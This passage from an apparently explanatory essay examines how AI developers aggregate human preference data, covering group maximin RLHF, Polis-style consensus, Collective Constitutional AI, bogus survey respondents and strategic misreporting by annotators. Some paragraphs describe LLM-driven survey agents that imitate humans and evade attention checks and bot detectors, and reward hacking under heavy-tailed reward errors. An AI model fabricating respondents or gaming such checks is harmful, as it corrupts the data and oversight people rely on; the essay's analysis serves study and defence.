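Developers can avoid clustering by using categories such as country, age or disability. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), for example, takes the parties and their moral weights as given. It also assumes honest feedback, and acknowledges later work showing that methods like its own can reward misreporting. Official categories are harder for a respondent to capture than clusters if somebody checks who belongs to them. But they make the choice of groups a political decision, and people who suffer the same harm may not share any category.

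### The lowest score depends on a convention

Group maximin requires knowing which group is worst off, but a group's comparisons reveal only the differences between its own scores. Adding 5 to every score in a group's reward model leaves all its predicted choices unchanged. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley-Terry score is unique only up to an additive constant.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half of a population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. With a separate reward model for each party, the lowest rewards are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the maximin rule picks B.

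Subtracting 0.6 from all of the second party's rewards changes them to −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4, and the model still predicts the same choices. But the lowest reward for each response is now −0.6 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the second party gets its favourite response, C. Nobody's preferences have changed, and no comparison between responses could show which set of rewards is right.

Mukherjee and colleagues recognise that each group's constant is arbitrary. They say that assuming a linear reward (a weighted sum of features of the text) restricts the possibilities enough to make groups comparable. This assumption does produce a definite number, but the zero point then comes from how a language model encodes text, and the respondents still haven't said how well off they are.

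A developer could instead measure every group's gain from the starting model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar convention to compare policies under worst-case rewards, setting the average reward under the starting policy to 0 and the variance to 1. Its worst cases are possible reward functions, not groups of people. This convention makes the starting model part of the value judgement. If the starting model in the example above produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, setting both parties' averages to 0 makes the lowest rewards −0.15 for A, −0.35 for B and −0.85 for C. A now wins because the model already favoured it. Setting the variance to 1 also overstates the stake of a group that hardly cares, just as scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 does.

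Asking people to rate how acceptable they find each response on a shared scale would give the zero point some meaning. It would also bring back the problem that some people rate more harshly than others, although averaging over a large group reduces the effect of these individual differences.

### Groups that no policy can satisfy

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids arbitrary constants by comparing prediction errors instead of rewards. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The predicted preference for one response over another depends on how much more training has raised the first response's probability than the second's, so any constant added to both rewards cancels out.

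The algorithm repeatedly draws a comparison, increases the weight of the group it came from according to the size of the error, and uses that weight to scale the next change to the policy. Groups with a history of large errors therefore influence the policy more. Ramesh and colleagues also divide by group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged. If two groups have equal weights, a comparison from a group of 10 then has 90 times the effect of one from a group of 900.

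They tested a version of the method with squared errors on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the largest error in any country and improved the lowest accuracy. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, Egypt and Japan started out worst even though they had more data than India or China, so the worst-served group is not always the smallest.

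Individual outliers had little chance to affect this test. The researchers trained the model to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random, so one respondent mattered only if she changed which answer was most popular. They also included the country's name in the prompt, so the model could answer differently for each country, which is easier than having to give everyone the same answer.

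A group can also have a large error because its answers are unpredictable. Suppose that one group prefers A to B 90% of the time and another consists of people clicking at random. With the usual logarithmic error, the lowest possible average error is 0.33 for the first group and 0.69 for the random clickers. The clickers' error is 0.69 only if the model predicts a 50-50 split, and it rises to 1.20 if the model predicts a 90% preference for A. Minimising the largest error with one shared policy therefore leads to a 50-50 prediction, regardless of the number of random clickers, so training leaves the balance between A and B unchanged.

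MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness if the developer sets every group's average score under the starting model to 0. With enough data, the reward model for a group of random clickers gives every response a score of 0. The lowest group average then can't exceed 0, which the starting model already achieves. Any change would incur the drift penalty without raising this minimum, so the best policy is the starting model, even if everybody else agrees on an improvement.

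In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) warn about this kind of failure in machine learning generally. Groups are often hard to define, and if another algorithm generates them, a few "outlier" groups may make worst-group training trivial. They suggest minimising the average error over the fraction p of groups with the highest error, which limits the weight of any one of m groups to 1/(pm).

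With 20 groups and p = 25%, the worst share is five groups, so no group can have more than a fifth of the weight. If 19 groups prefer A 90% of the time and the last one clicks at random, the best prediction is that A is chosen (4 × 0.9 + 0.5)/5, or 82%, of the time, instead of 50%. The clickers still have four times the influence they would have in an equal average of the groups, but can no longer cancel the training. The protection works as long as outlier groups make up a small part of the worst share, which five such groups could fill completely.

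The same formula can treat each person as a group, so the developer doesn't need to define groups. With 1,000 people and p = 10%, the developer would maximise the average utility of the 100 least satisfied, and one outlier among them would have a weight of 1%. Ramesh and colleagues suggest another compromise, a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance, but they leave the developer to choose its value. They acknowledge that worst-group training can make average performance worse, and that it offers little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn.

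### What the drift penalty can prevent

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much an outlier group can change the policy. Suppose the starting model gives response A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. Most groups score A at 2 and C at 0, while an outlier group scores A at 0 and C at 2. The outlier group starts with the lowest average score, so MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy towards C.

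With β = 1, C's odds can rise by a factor of at most exp(2), or about 7.4, and C ends up in 6.9% of responses. With β = 5, the penalty is too weak to affect the result, so C rises to 50%, where the groups are equally well off, as it would with no penalty.

A strong penalty therefore protects people best against responses that the starting model hardly ever gives. But it limits those responses whether they would make things worse or better. If everyone gave C a score of 2 and A a score of 0, a developer using β = 1 would still hold C to 6.9%.

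The penalty can also fail when a reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rare enough ("light-tailed"), relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy become more useful. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

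For example, suppose that a response with a starting probability of one in a million has a mistaken score of 10,000. Giving it 1% of the probability raises the average score by 100, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Capping scores would rule out this example. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they did not study reward models for tiny groups, where a few strange comparisons may have more effect.

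### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, an online tool for large discussions, uses a milder way to protect groups. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software then identifies what The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. To find statements with broad support, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together:

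group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

This method applies the Nash product to groups, multiplying their rates of agreement instead of utilities. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in another scores 0.38, while a statement with 70% in both scores 0.49. The product rises when any group becomes more favourable, whereas the group maximin score rises only when the least favourable group does.

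The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula allows even one small group, if united in opposition, to stop a statement from scoring highly. However, Polis can soften the effect of very small groups by estimating each share as:

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

A person who is the only member of her group contributes a factor of 1/3 to a statement's score if she disagrees and 2/3 if she agrees, so she can halve the score but can't reduce it to zero. If all the members of a group of ten disagree, they contribute 1/12 instead of 11/12, which divides the score by eleven. A group's power to block a statement therefore grows with its size, unlike in group maximin. The result still depends on how the software draws the groups, as the project points out.

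In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this measure to train a language model. They had 1,002 US adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, in an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project announced in 2023. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides training.

Much of the protection against outliers came before the formula was applied. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding their own. Moderators then cut 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly written to understand. They also removed requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity.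 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this required judgement. Moderation applied only to statements, so a careless or hostile participant could still vote on those that remained.

The software found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which is equivalent to 85% agreement in both groups. A statement with unanimous support in one group needed 72% support in the other to be kept.

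Each statement received at most about 139 votes on average (38,252 votes across 275 statements), fewer than the sizes of the groups suggest. If both groups voted at similar rates, about 49 of those votes came from the smaller group. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, one of these 49 people switching from "agree" to "disagree" would lower its score by 0.017, while the same switch in the larger group would lower it by 0.009. A few votes could therefore decide whether a statement near the cut-off became a principle, but could not keep out a popular one.

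*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is true in that no principle could pass without wide support, but a majority was not enough. If everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one had agreed with a statement, it would have had 79% support overall but a score of only 0.40.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers didn't train a third model on statements chosen by simple majority, so the results can't show how much the group formula contributed. Participants mostly agreed anyway, and the median statement scored 0.70.

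Under one principle that passed, the model should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The principle passed because most people in both opinion groups supported it. Disabled participants had no group of their own, because Polis groups people by how they vote, and people who share a need but otherwise vote like everyone else end up spread across several groups. If the majority had rejected the principle, the formula would have given disabled participants no special protection.

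## Telling a sincere minority from careless or fabricated answers

In the earlier example with three options, one respondent's ratings of 0 for A and B made the maximin rule pick C. That may be the right result if she meant those ratings, but it is absurd if she wasn't reading the questions, and her recorded ratings are the same in both cases.

### Four causes of one record

A fringe respondent might have given these ratings because she sincerely finds A and B intolerable. A careless or joking respondent might have given them without thinking about the options. A labelling error, such as mixing up two columns in a spreadsheet, could have turned a different answer into this one. Or the respondent may be fabricated, in which case perhaps nobody holds the view.

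A developer who knew why an answer was an outlier would treat each case differently. A sincere fringe respondent should count. A careless respondent also has values, but the developer would have to ask again to learn them. The developer can correct a labelling error if the original answer survives, and should delete a fabricated respondent.

Even researchers who study bad data often can't tell what caused a suspect answer. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, sorted interviews only into credible and "bogus" ones. They didn't try to separate bots from careless humans, because either could have produced the same nonsense.

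### Why reports alone cannot settle the question

Suppose 95% of a survey's reports come from an ordinary public and 5% form a cluster far from the rest. The cluster might come from a sincere minority, or from an attacker who copied exactly what such a minority would say. The data is the same in both cases, so any aggregation rule treats them the same way. The rule therefore can't protect a sincere minority without making the same concession to an attacker.

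This *identification argument* has three premises:

1. The rule has no input except the reports.
2. A real minority could sincerely have submitted any outlying cluster.
3. A fabricated bloc can be as large as the minority.

It follows that no rule can protect every minority of a given share and also ignore every fabricated bloc of that share.

Compromise doesn't avoid the problem. Let t₁ be the right target if the cluster is sincere and t₀ the right target if it is fabricated. For any target t that the developer chooses:

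|t − t₁| + |t − t₀| ≥ |t₁ − t₀|

The target must therefore differ from t₁ or t₀ by at least half the gap between them. The size of that gap depends on the rule. In the earlier survey with a single answer of 10, the two targets are 3.07 and 3 under the mean, but 6 and 3 under the midrange.

### Which extreme answers could be sincere

The second premise is false for some questions of fact. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which 5.8% of respondents said they had suffered a fatal heart attack. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine in one *opt-in* survey, where people signed themselves up instead of being selected at random.

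Questions about values rarely have impossible answers. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust "is a myth". Some people do believe this, so agreeing did not by itself show that an answer was insincere. Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel that it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of the under-30s agreed. If 3% is also the true rate among the opt-in poll's genuine young respondents, then at least 17.5% of its young respondents were bogus, and they made up about seven in eight of those who agreed.

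A real minority can still exist among the false answers. Litman and colleagues recount a national study of adolescents in which 253 people reported having used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met them confirmed only two. Accepting every answer would lead a developer to design mostly for people who didn't have the need, but deleting them all would exclude the two who did.

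### How common bogus answers are

Kennedy and colleagues compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources in 2019. They counted a respondent as bogus for taking the survey more than once, reporting a home outside the United States, approving of everything, or repeatedly giving written answers unrelated to the question. For example, some people pasted in biographies of George Washington when asked what they wanted leaders in Washington to get done. Bogus respondents made up 7% of the sample from a website for paid online tasks, 4% to 6% of each of three opt-in samples, and 1% of each of two panels recruited by address.

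The usual checks caught few of the bogus respondents. About 84% passed a question designed to catch inattention, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

Bogus respondents also tended to say yes. Of those flagged, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of the Obamacare health care law. Under the maximin rule, this habit is harmless when respondents rate how good each option is, because someone who rates everything highly vetoes nothing. But when respondents answer whether each option is *unacceptable*, someone who says yes every time vetoes every option.

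Bogus respondents often claim to belong to minorities, which is also a problem for rules that protect groups. In the 2019 interviews, 30% of bogus respondents identified as Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. These figures imply that about 12% of self-described Hispanic respondents were bogus, against 3% of the others. One reason is that the survey asked about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, and someone clicking at random answers "yes" half the time. Applying group maximin to claimed ethnicity would therefore give extra protection to the group with the highest share of bogus respondents.

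### The chance of at least one bad answer

For a rule that a single report can decide, the relevant figure is the chance that a survey contains at least one answer that is both bogus and extreme. If each answer independently has a probability r of being both, then in a survey of n people:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose 5% of respondents are bogus and one in fifty of those gives an extreme answer to the question. Then r is 0.1%, as in the first row of this table.

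| Bogus and extreme | 1,000 respondents | 5,000 respondents | 50,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Screening out 90% of the bad answers moves the survey down one row, but making the survey ten times larger cancels the benefit. Under the maximin rule or the midrange, collecting more data makes this kind of contamination more likely, even though it usually makes an estimate safer.

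### What repeated questions and stated reasons add

The first premise is one that developers can do something about, since they can collect more than the reports. How much a check helps depends on how differently sincere and bogus respondents perform on it:

odds of sincerity after passing = odds before × (share of sincere who pass / share of bogus who pass)

Suppose a survey of 10,000 people contains five sincere extreme answers and ten bogus ones. If 95% of sincere respondents and 10% of bogus respondents pass a check, about five sincere answers and one bogus answer remain, so the sincere share rises from 33% to 83%. The attention question used by Kennedy and colleagues was far weaker. Because 84% of bogus respondents passed it, it could multiply the odds that an answer was sincere by at most 1.19.

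Litman and colleagues showed that follow-up checks can expose careless or false answers. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. The researchers repeated the survey on two samples, of 600 and 688 people, and got the same 4%. In the second sample, only 12 of the people who reported swallowing a cleaning product passed the checks for attention and for saying yes to everything. When asked whether they had meant to answer yes, three confirmed it. Two of them said they had swallowed the product by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old with four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds, and gave a string of random letters as an explanation for the practice.

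Some earlier answers turned out to be misunderstandings. One person who had reported drinking soapy water wrote that their mother had once washed out their mouth for cursing. But people who reported spraying themselves or their clothes with alcohol often described clearly what they had done. Asking for reasons can therefore help identify a sincere minority as well as a false one. For example, a blind user who rejects an output could explain that her screen reader can't interpret it.

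These checks can also exclude the people a developer most wants to hear from. Kennedy and colleagues call admitting only workers with approval ratings of at least 95% "a dubious criterion" for polls meant to represent people of all abilities and education levels. Asking for written reasons could likewise count against people who find writing hard.

### AI-generated respondents

Coherent answers and plausible reasons are weaker evidence of sincerity now that language models can produce both. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automatic survey-taker from a commercial model and a prompt of about 500 words. Each run had an invented age, education, income and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. The program imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials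 of standard attention-check questions.

It also gave reasons that suited its invented identity, and spelled worse when that identity had less education. Readers may not be able to tell such answers from human ones. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites a study in which AI-generated texts were recognised only about 40% of the time. Real participants may also use AI to write their reasons. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, although that alone doesn't prove they used a language model.

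Without special instructions, Westwood's program was not especially extreme. On a questionnaire about wanting chaos, it never endorsed two statements, probably because of the model's safety training. But extra instructions easily changed its answers. It normally named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time after a single added sentence told it never to answer negatively about China. When told to favour one political party, it did so but still reported the party affiliation of its invented identity.

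Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and the race was very close. Under a maximin rule, a single such respondent could be enough to change the result.

This tested whether a program can complete a survey, but not whether it can get into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that survey companies keep long-term records of each account's behaviour and devices, so a fabricated respondent would need a credible history as well as credible answers. (One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.) Their objection is fair, and it shows why the first premise matters, because an account history is information that the reports don't contain.

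### How many get through

The share of survey responses that appear to come from AI agents varies greatly between platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that best separated the two groups, which used typing patterns, questions that are easy for AI but very hard for people, instructions hidden in transparent text, and signs of automated browsing. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent working alone did. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on one version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

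Some respondents who failed the tests were human, since people at home can paste text or look up answers. The tests also missed some AI agents. When a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial agent, a third of its completed surveys passed.

A study funded by Prolific found less AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The participants had high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. Both studies found MTurk much worse than the other sources, so where a developer recruits probably matters more than which overall estimate is right.

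Many suspicious respondents are real people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research on MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. When researchers showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian names. The researchers then met some of them in video interviews, which can show that a respondent exists and speaks the language, but not that they answered the survey carefully. Repeated questions can help detect carelessness and recording mistakes, which identity checks miss, as well as invented people.

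The cost of running a survey agent is another defence, but how well it works depends on the motive of the person using it. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who deploy survey agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all the detection tests built an agent that was never caught, without trying to evade the check for automated browsing. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants were paid $1. It would be useless for earning money, but $6.23 is very little for someone who wants to veto an AI system's behaviour.

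A developer doesn't have to investigate every respondent. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies groups whose recorded membership is partly wrong, and shows how a small extra dataset with both the recorded and the true membership can support fairness guarantees for the true groups. Checking a few hundred respondents in person could similarly reveal that most claims to a rare need are false. This would give the developer a rate of false claims for the whole survey, but it wouldn't show which of the unchecked claims are true.

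### Discarding the answers a model fits worst

The third premise fails if the developer knows that fabricated blocs are smaller than any minority that needs protection. For example, if at most 1% of reports are fabricated and every such minority accounts for at least 10% of them, a rule could disregard the most troublesome 1% of reports and still respond to the minority.

*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes a survey whose responses jumped from 32 after three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth, most of them suspected to be AI-generated. If only the first 32 had been genuine, they would have made up 1.4% of the data, and a rule that discards small clusters would have removed the real participants.

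Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, turned the idea into a training method. They began with a form of worst-case training, described earlier, that treats each record as its own group and minimises the average error over the fraction α of records with the highest error. Outliers usually have high error, so this training gives them extra weight.

The researchers first showed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. With the original 5,049 training records, worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group, and its accuracy fluctuated. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records it fitted worst, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, worst-case training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly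 worse, but worst-case training became inaccurate and unstable again.

The label-flipping test is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. The 1,000 removed records had only been hard to predict, and some may have accurately described unusual people.

At each training step, DORO ranks a batch of records by their current error, drops the share ε with the highest error, and applies worst-case training to the rest. With a batch of 1,000 records, an ε of 1% and an α of 10%, it would drop ten records and train on the worst 99 of the remaining 990. The table shows percentage accuracy for the worst-served group in three datasets, using one common version of worst-case training.

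| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | With DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Dropping the worst-fitted records therefore helped the worst-served group in these tests. But those records may belong to the people worst-case training is supposed to protect. Suppose ten of 1,000 users are blind and the current model serves them worst. With an ε of 1%, DORO drops those ten. The model then learns nothing from them, so its errors on them will probably be the highest at the next step too.

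The CelebA results suggest that the safe range for ε can be narrow. As ε rose, the worst-served group's accuracy first improved and then fell. The best value was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues guess is close to the real share of bad records. The smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so dropping 1% could have removed all of it.

Their theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. If the average squared error is at most σ², they prove that the worst-served group's average error is no more than the larger of two numbers. One is three times the error that DORO minimises, and the other is:

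3σ/α × √(ε / (1 − ε))

Here α is the smallest group's share. Even without DORO, a group with share α can't have an average error above σ/√α, because a higher one would push the squared error of the whole dataset over σ². DORO's guarantee improves on this bound only if α is more than about nine times ε, so a developer who discards 1% gets no useful guarantee for a minority of 5%.

Zhai and colleagues also prove a limit for any method that has only the contaminated data. In the worst case, its error must be at least proportional to √ε if nothing is known beyond the bound on squared errors. This is close to the identification argument, since the contaminated data doesn't show which part is clean. In their experiments, however, the researchers also had a separate dataset in which they knew everyone's group. They used it to choose ε and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose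 without it.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, refine earlier methods of finding outliers by considering the direction in which each record would change the model, as well as the size of its error. A record gets a high weight only if learning from it would also help other badly served records, and the method can remove records that would change the model in an unusual direction. This may catch random mistakes, which would change the model in many different directions. But records from a sincere minority with a rare need would also change it in an unusual direction, and an attacker can copy those records.

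Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, give a more general theory. They separate bad training data from later changes in the population a model serves, which earlier methods often mixed together. In their setting, an adversary may inspect the training data and replace any share ε of it, and the model must still perform well on every population that differs from the clean one by a limited average amount. They avoid the kind of worst-case training that DORO repairs, because that training gives extreme records more weight.

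The method's error is provably at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated records, so reducing contamination from 4% to 1% would halve the bound. The proof covers models that base each prediction on a weighted sum of features, which are far simpler than language models. It also includes no separate guarantee for a minority that makes up less than ε of the data, because an adversary could have written all of that minority's records.

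## Exaggeration by real respondents

Checks for identity and attention can't catch a genuine respondent who reads every question carefully and then overstates her views. Whether she gains by doing so depends on the aggregation rule. A rule is *strategyproof* if no respondent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report:

her utility from (true report, others' reports) ≥ her utility from (any false report, others' reports)

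Both sides use her real preferences, not the ones she claims to have.

### Overstating a rating

In the earlier example, 99 people answered 2, 3 or 4 in equal numbers, with a mean of 3. If those answers were honest and everyone prefers a result closer to their own number, one person who wants 4 can raise the mean to 3.06 by reporting 10. If everyone exaggerates to pull the mean toward their own number, the 33 people who want 4 report 10 and the other 66 report 0, which puts the mean at 3.33. The exaggerations largely cancel out in the mean, but the developer's data now show a deeply divided public instead of one that nearly agrees.

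The midrange rewards lying much more. If everyone else is honest, a person who wants 4 can get it by reporting 6. If someone who wants 2 responds by reporting 0, she can report 8 to bring the result back to 4. Her opponent can't go below 0, so the person with more room to exaggerate wins.

She can't gain by exaggerating when the median is used here. The median is already below what she wants, so reporting 10 instead of 4 leaves it at 3, and a report below 3 could only lower it. Procaccia and Shah likewise note in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* that people who want an estimate to be close to their own value can manipulate the sample mean but not the sample median. More data may not help the mean either. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015) recounts a finding about strategic sensors whose reports are combined with the best linear estimator. Honest reporting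 was not an equilibrium, because some sensor could do better by deviating, and at the equilibrium the estimate got worse as the number of sensors grew.

### A false dislike

Annotators who only compare pairs of responses can't give extreme scores, but they can still exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer estimates her weights from her choices, so she can overstate a slight preference by picking her favourite more consistently than she would if she were honest. She can also invent a preference by choosing as if she had different weights.

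Their example for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group with the lowest average reward, has two annotators and two responses. Suppose the annotators are Dana and Eli, and the features are detail and warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, while response B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Dana cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0). Eli's are (1/2, 1/2).

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
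|---|---|---|
| Dana, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Eli, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Dana, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the lowest utility is 1/2 for A and 3/8 for B, so the rule picks A. If Dana pretends to dislike warmth, A's lowest reported utility falls to 0 and the rule picks B. Her real utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Eli's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.56, but the lie defeats the rule's purpose of protecting whoever is worst off.

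Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and treat the policy as choosing one response. If it could mix the two responses, Dana's lie would get her B 57% of the time. Claiming a weight of −10 on warmth would raise that to 93%, so her influence depends on how large a weight she is allowed to claim. In a real group of annotators, averaging would also dilute her lie.

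The same trick works against averages. If Eli cares only about warmth, with weights of (0, 1), A has a higher total utility than B, 1 versus 3/4. Dana's false report of (1, −1) cuts A's reported total to 1/2, so B wins and Eli gets nothing. Requiring all weight vectors to have the same length wouldn't prevent this. Dana would report (0.71, −0.71), and B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

A developer can measure this weakness by *regret*, the most that a respondent could gain by misreporting. Dana's regret in the MaxMin example is 1/4. An and Du describe how designers of automated auctions train a neural network to keep regret low while a second procedure searches for profitable lies. They warn that a weak search can miss the most profitable lie and make the auction look safer than it is.

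### One annotator against a hundred

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how a single annotator can ruin the result for everyone else under a rule that maximises average welfare. They use Zhong and colleagues' Pessimistic Social Welfare method and assume unlimited data to rule out estimation errors.

In the following version, there are 101 annotators, and each one's set of weights can have a length of at most 1. A hundred honest annotators care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.01. The last annotator cares only about humour and gives it a weight of 1. Nobody cares about formality.

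| | Accuracy | Humour | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

If everyone is honest, A's total utility is 100 × 0.01 × 0.9999, or 0.9999, and B's is 0.01. But if the last annotator claims to care only about formality, with the full weight of 1, B's reported total rises to 0.99995 and B narrowly wins. That annotator gains 0.01, while the group loses 99% of the attainable utility.

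The published abstract says that one strategic annotator can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment". This is true of the share of welfare lost, but the absolute loss is much smaller than the proof suggests, because the paper defines welfare as an average and the proof reports totals. In the proof's example, average welfare falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001, on a scale where one person's utility could be as high as 1. Adding annotators to this example would make the largest possible average loss even smaller.

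The example also depends on everybody else caring very little. Each honest annotator's weight is a hundredth of the permitted maximum, so together they only just match one liar. If each weight were 0.02, A would win by about two to one. If each were 0.1, it would take ten liars to make B win. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where most people are nearly indifferent, especially if the form allows much stronger answers than people normally give.

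### Why no rule is safe in every case

The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1975, applies to voting rules that don't use chance and under which at least three options can win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always choose the favourite of one fixed voter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this limit to RLHF by recasting an election as a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. An annotator gives her favourite a utility of 1, her second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to the training method too.

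Suppose there are ten annotators, and the dictator assigns response A a utility of 1 and response B a utility of 0.99, while the other nine assign A almost 0 and B 1. The rule picks A because the dictator prefers it, so the average utility is about 0.1, when B would have produced an average of 0.999. A rule could avoid having a dictator by only ever choosing between the same two responses, but everyone might dislike both.

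Choosing a dictator at random doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each of the ten annotators has a favourite that nobody else likes, and all ten give the same compromise a utility of 0.99. A randomly chosen annotator picks her own favourite, so the compromise never wins and the average utility is again about 0.1. Gibbard proved in 1978 that strategyproof rules that use chance can only mix dictatorships with rules confined to two options. When there are many possible compromises, those two will rarely include the right one.

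The general result is that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can lose at least this share of the attainable welfare:

(k − 1) / k

The share is 90% for ten annotators and 99.9% for a thousand. These worst cases depend on a particular pattern of preferences. If nine out of ten annotators have the same favourite, a randomly chosen annotator will pick it 90% of the time.

The theorem also applies to rankings, where respondents can't overstate how strongly they feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF can give annotators a reason to misreport. In the earlier Borda example, B beat the majority's favourite, A, by 0.7 to 0.6. If 21 of the 60 annotators who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's score drops to 0.595 and A wins, so in this case misreporting produces the result the majority wants.

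### Voting on two answers at a time

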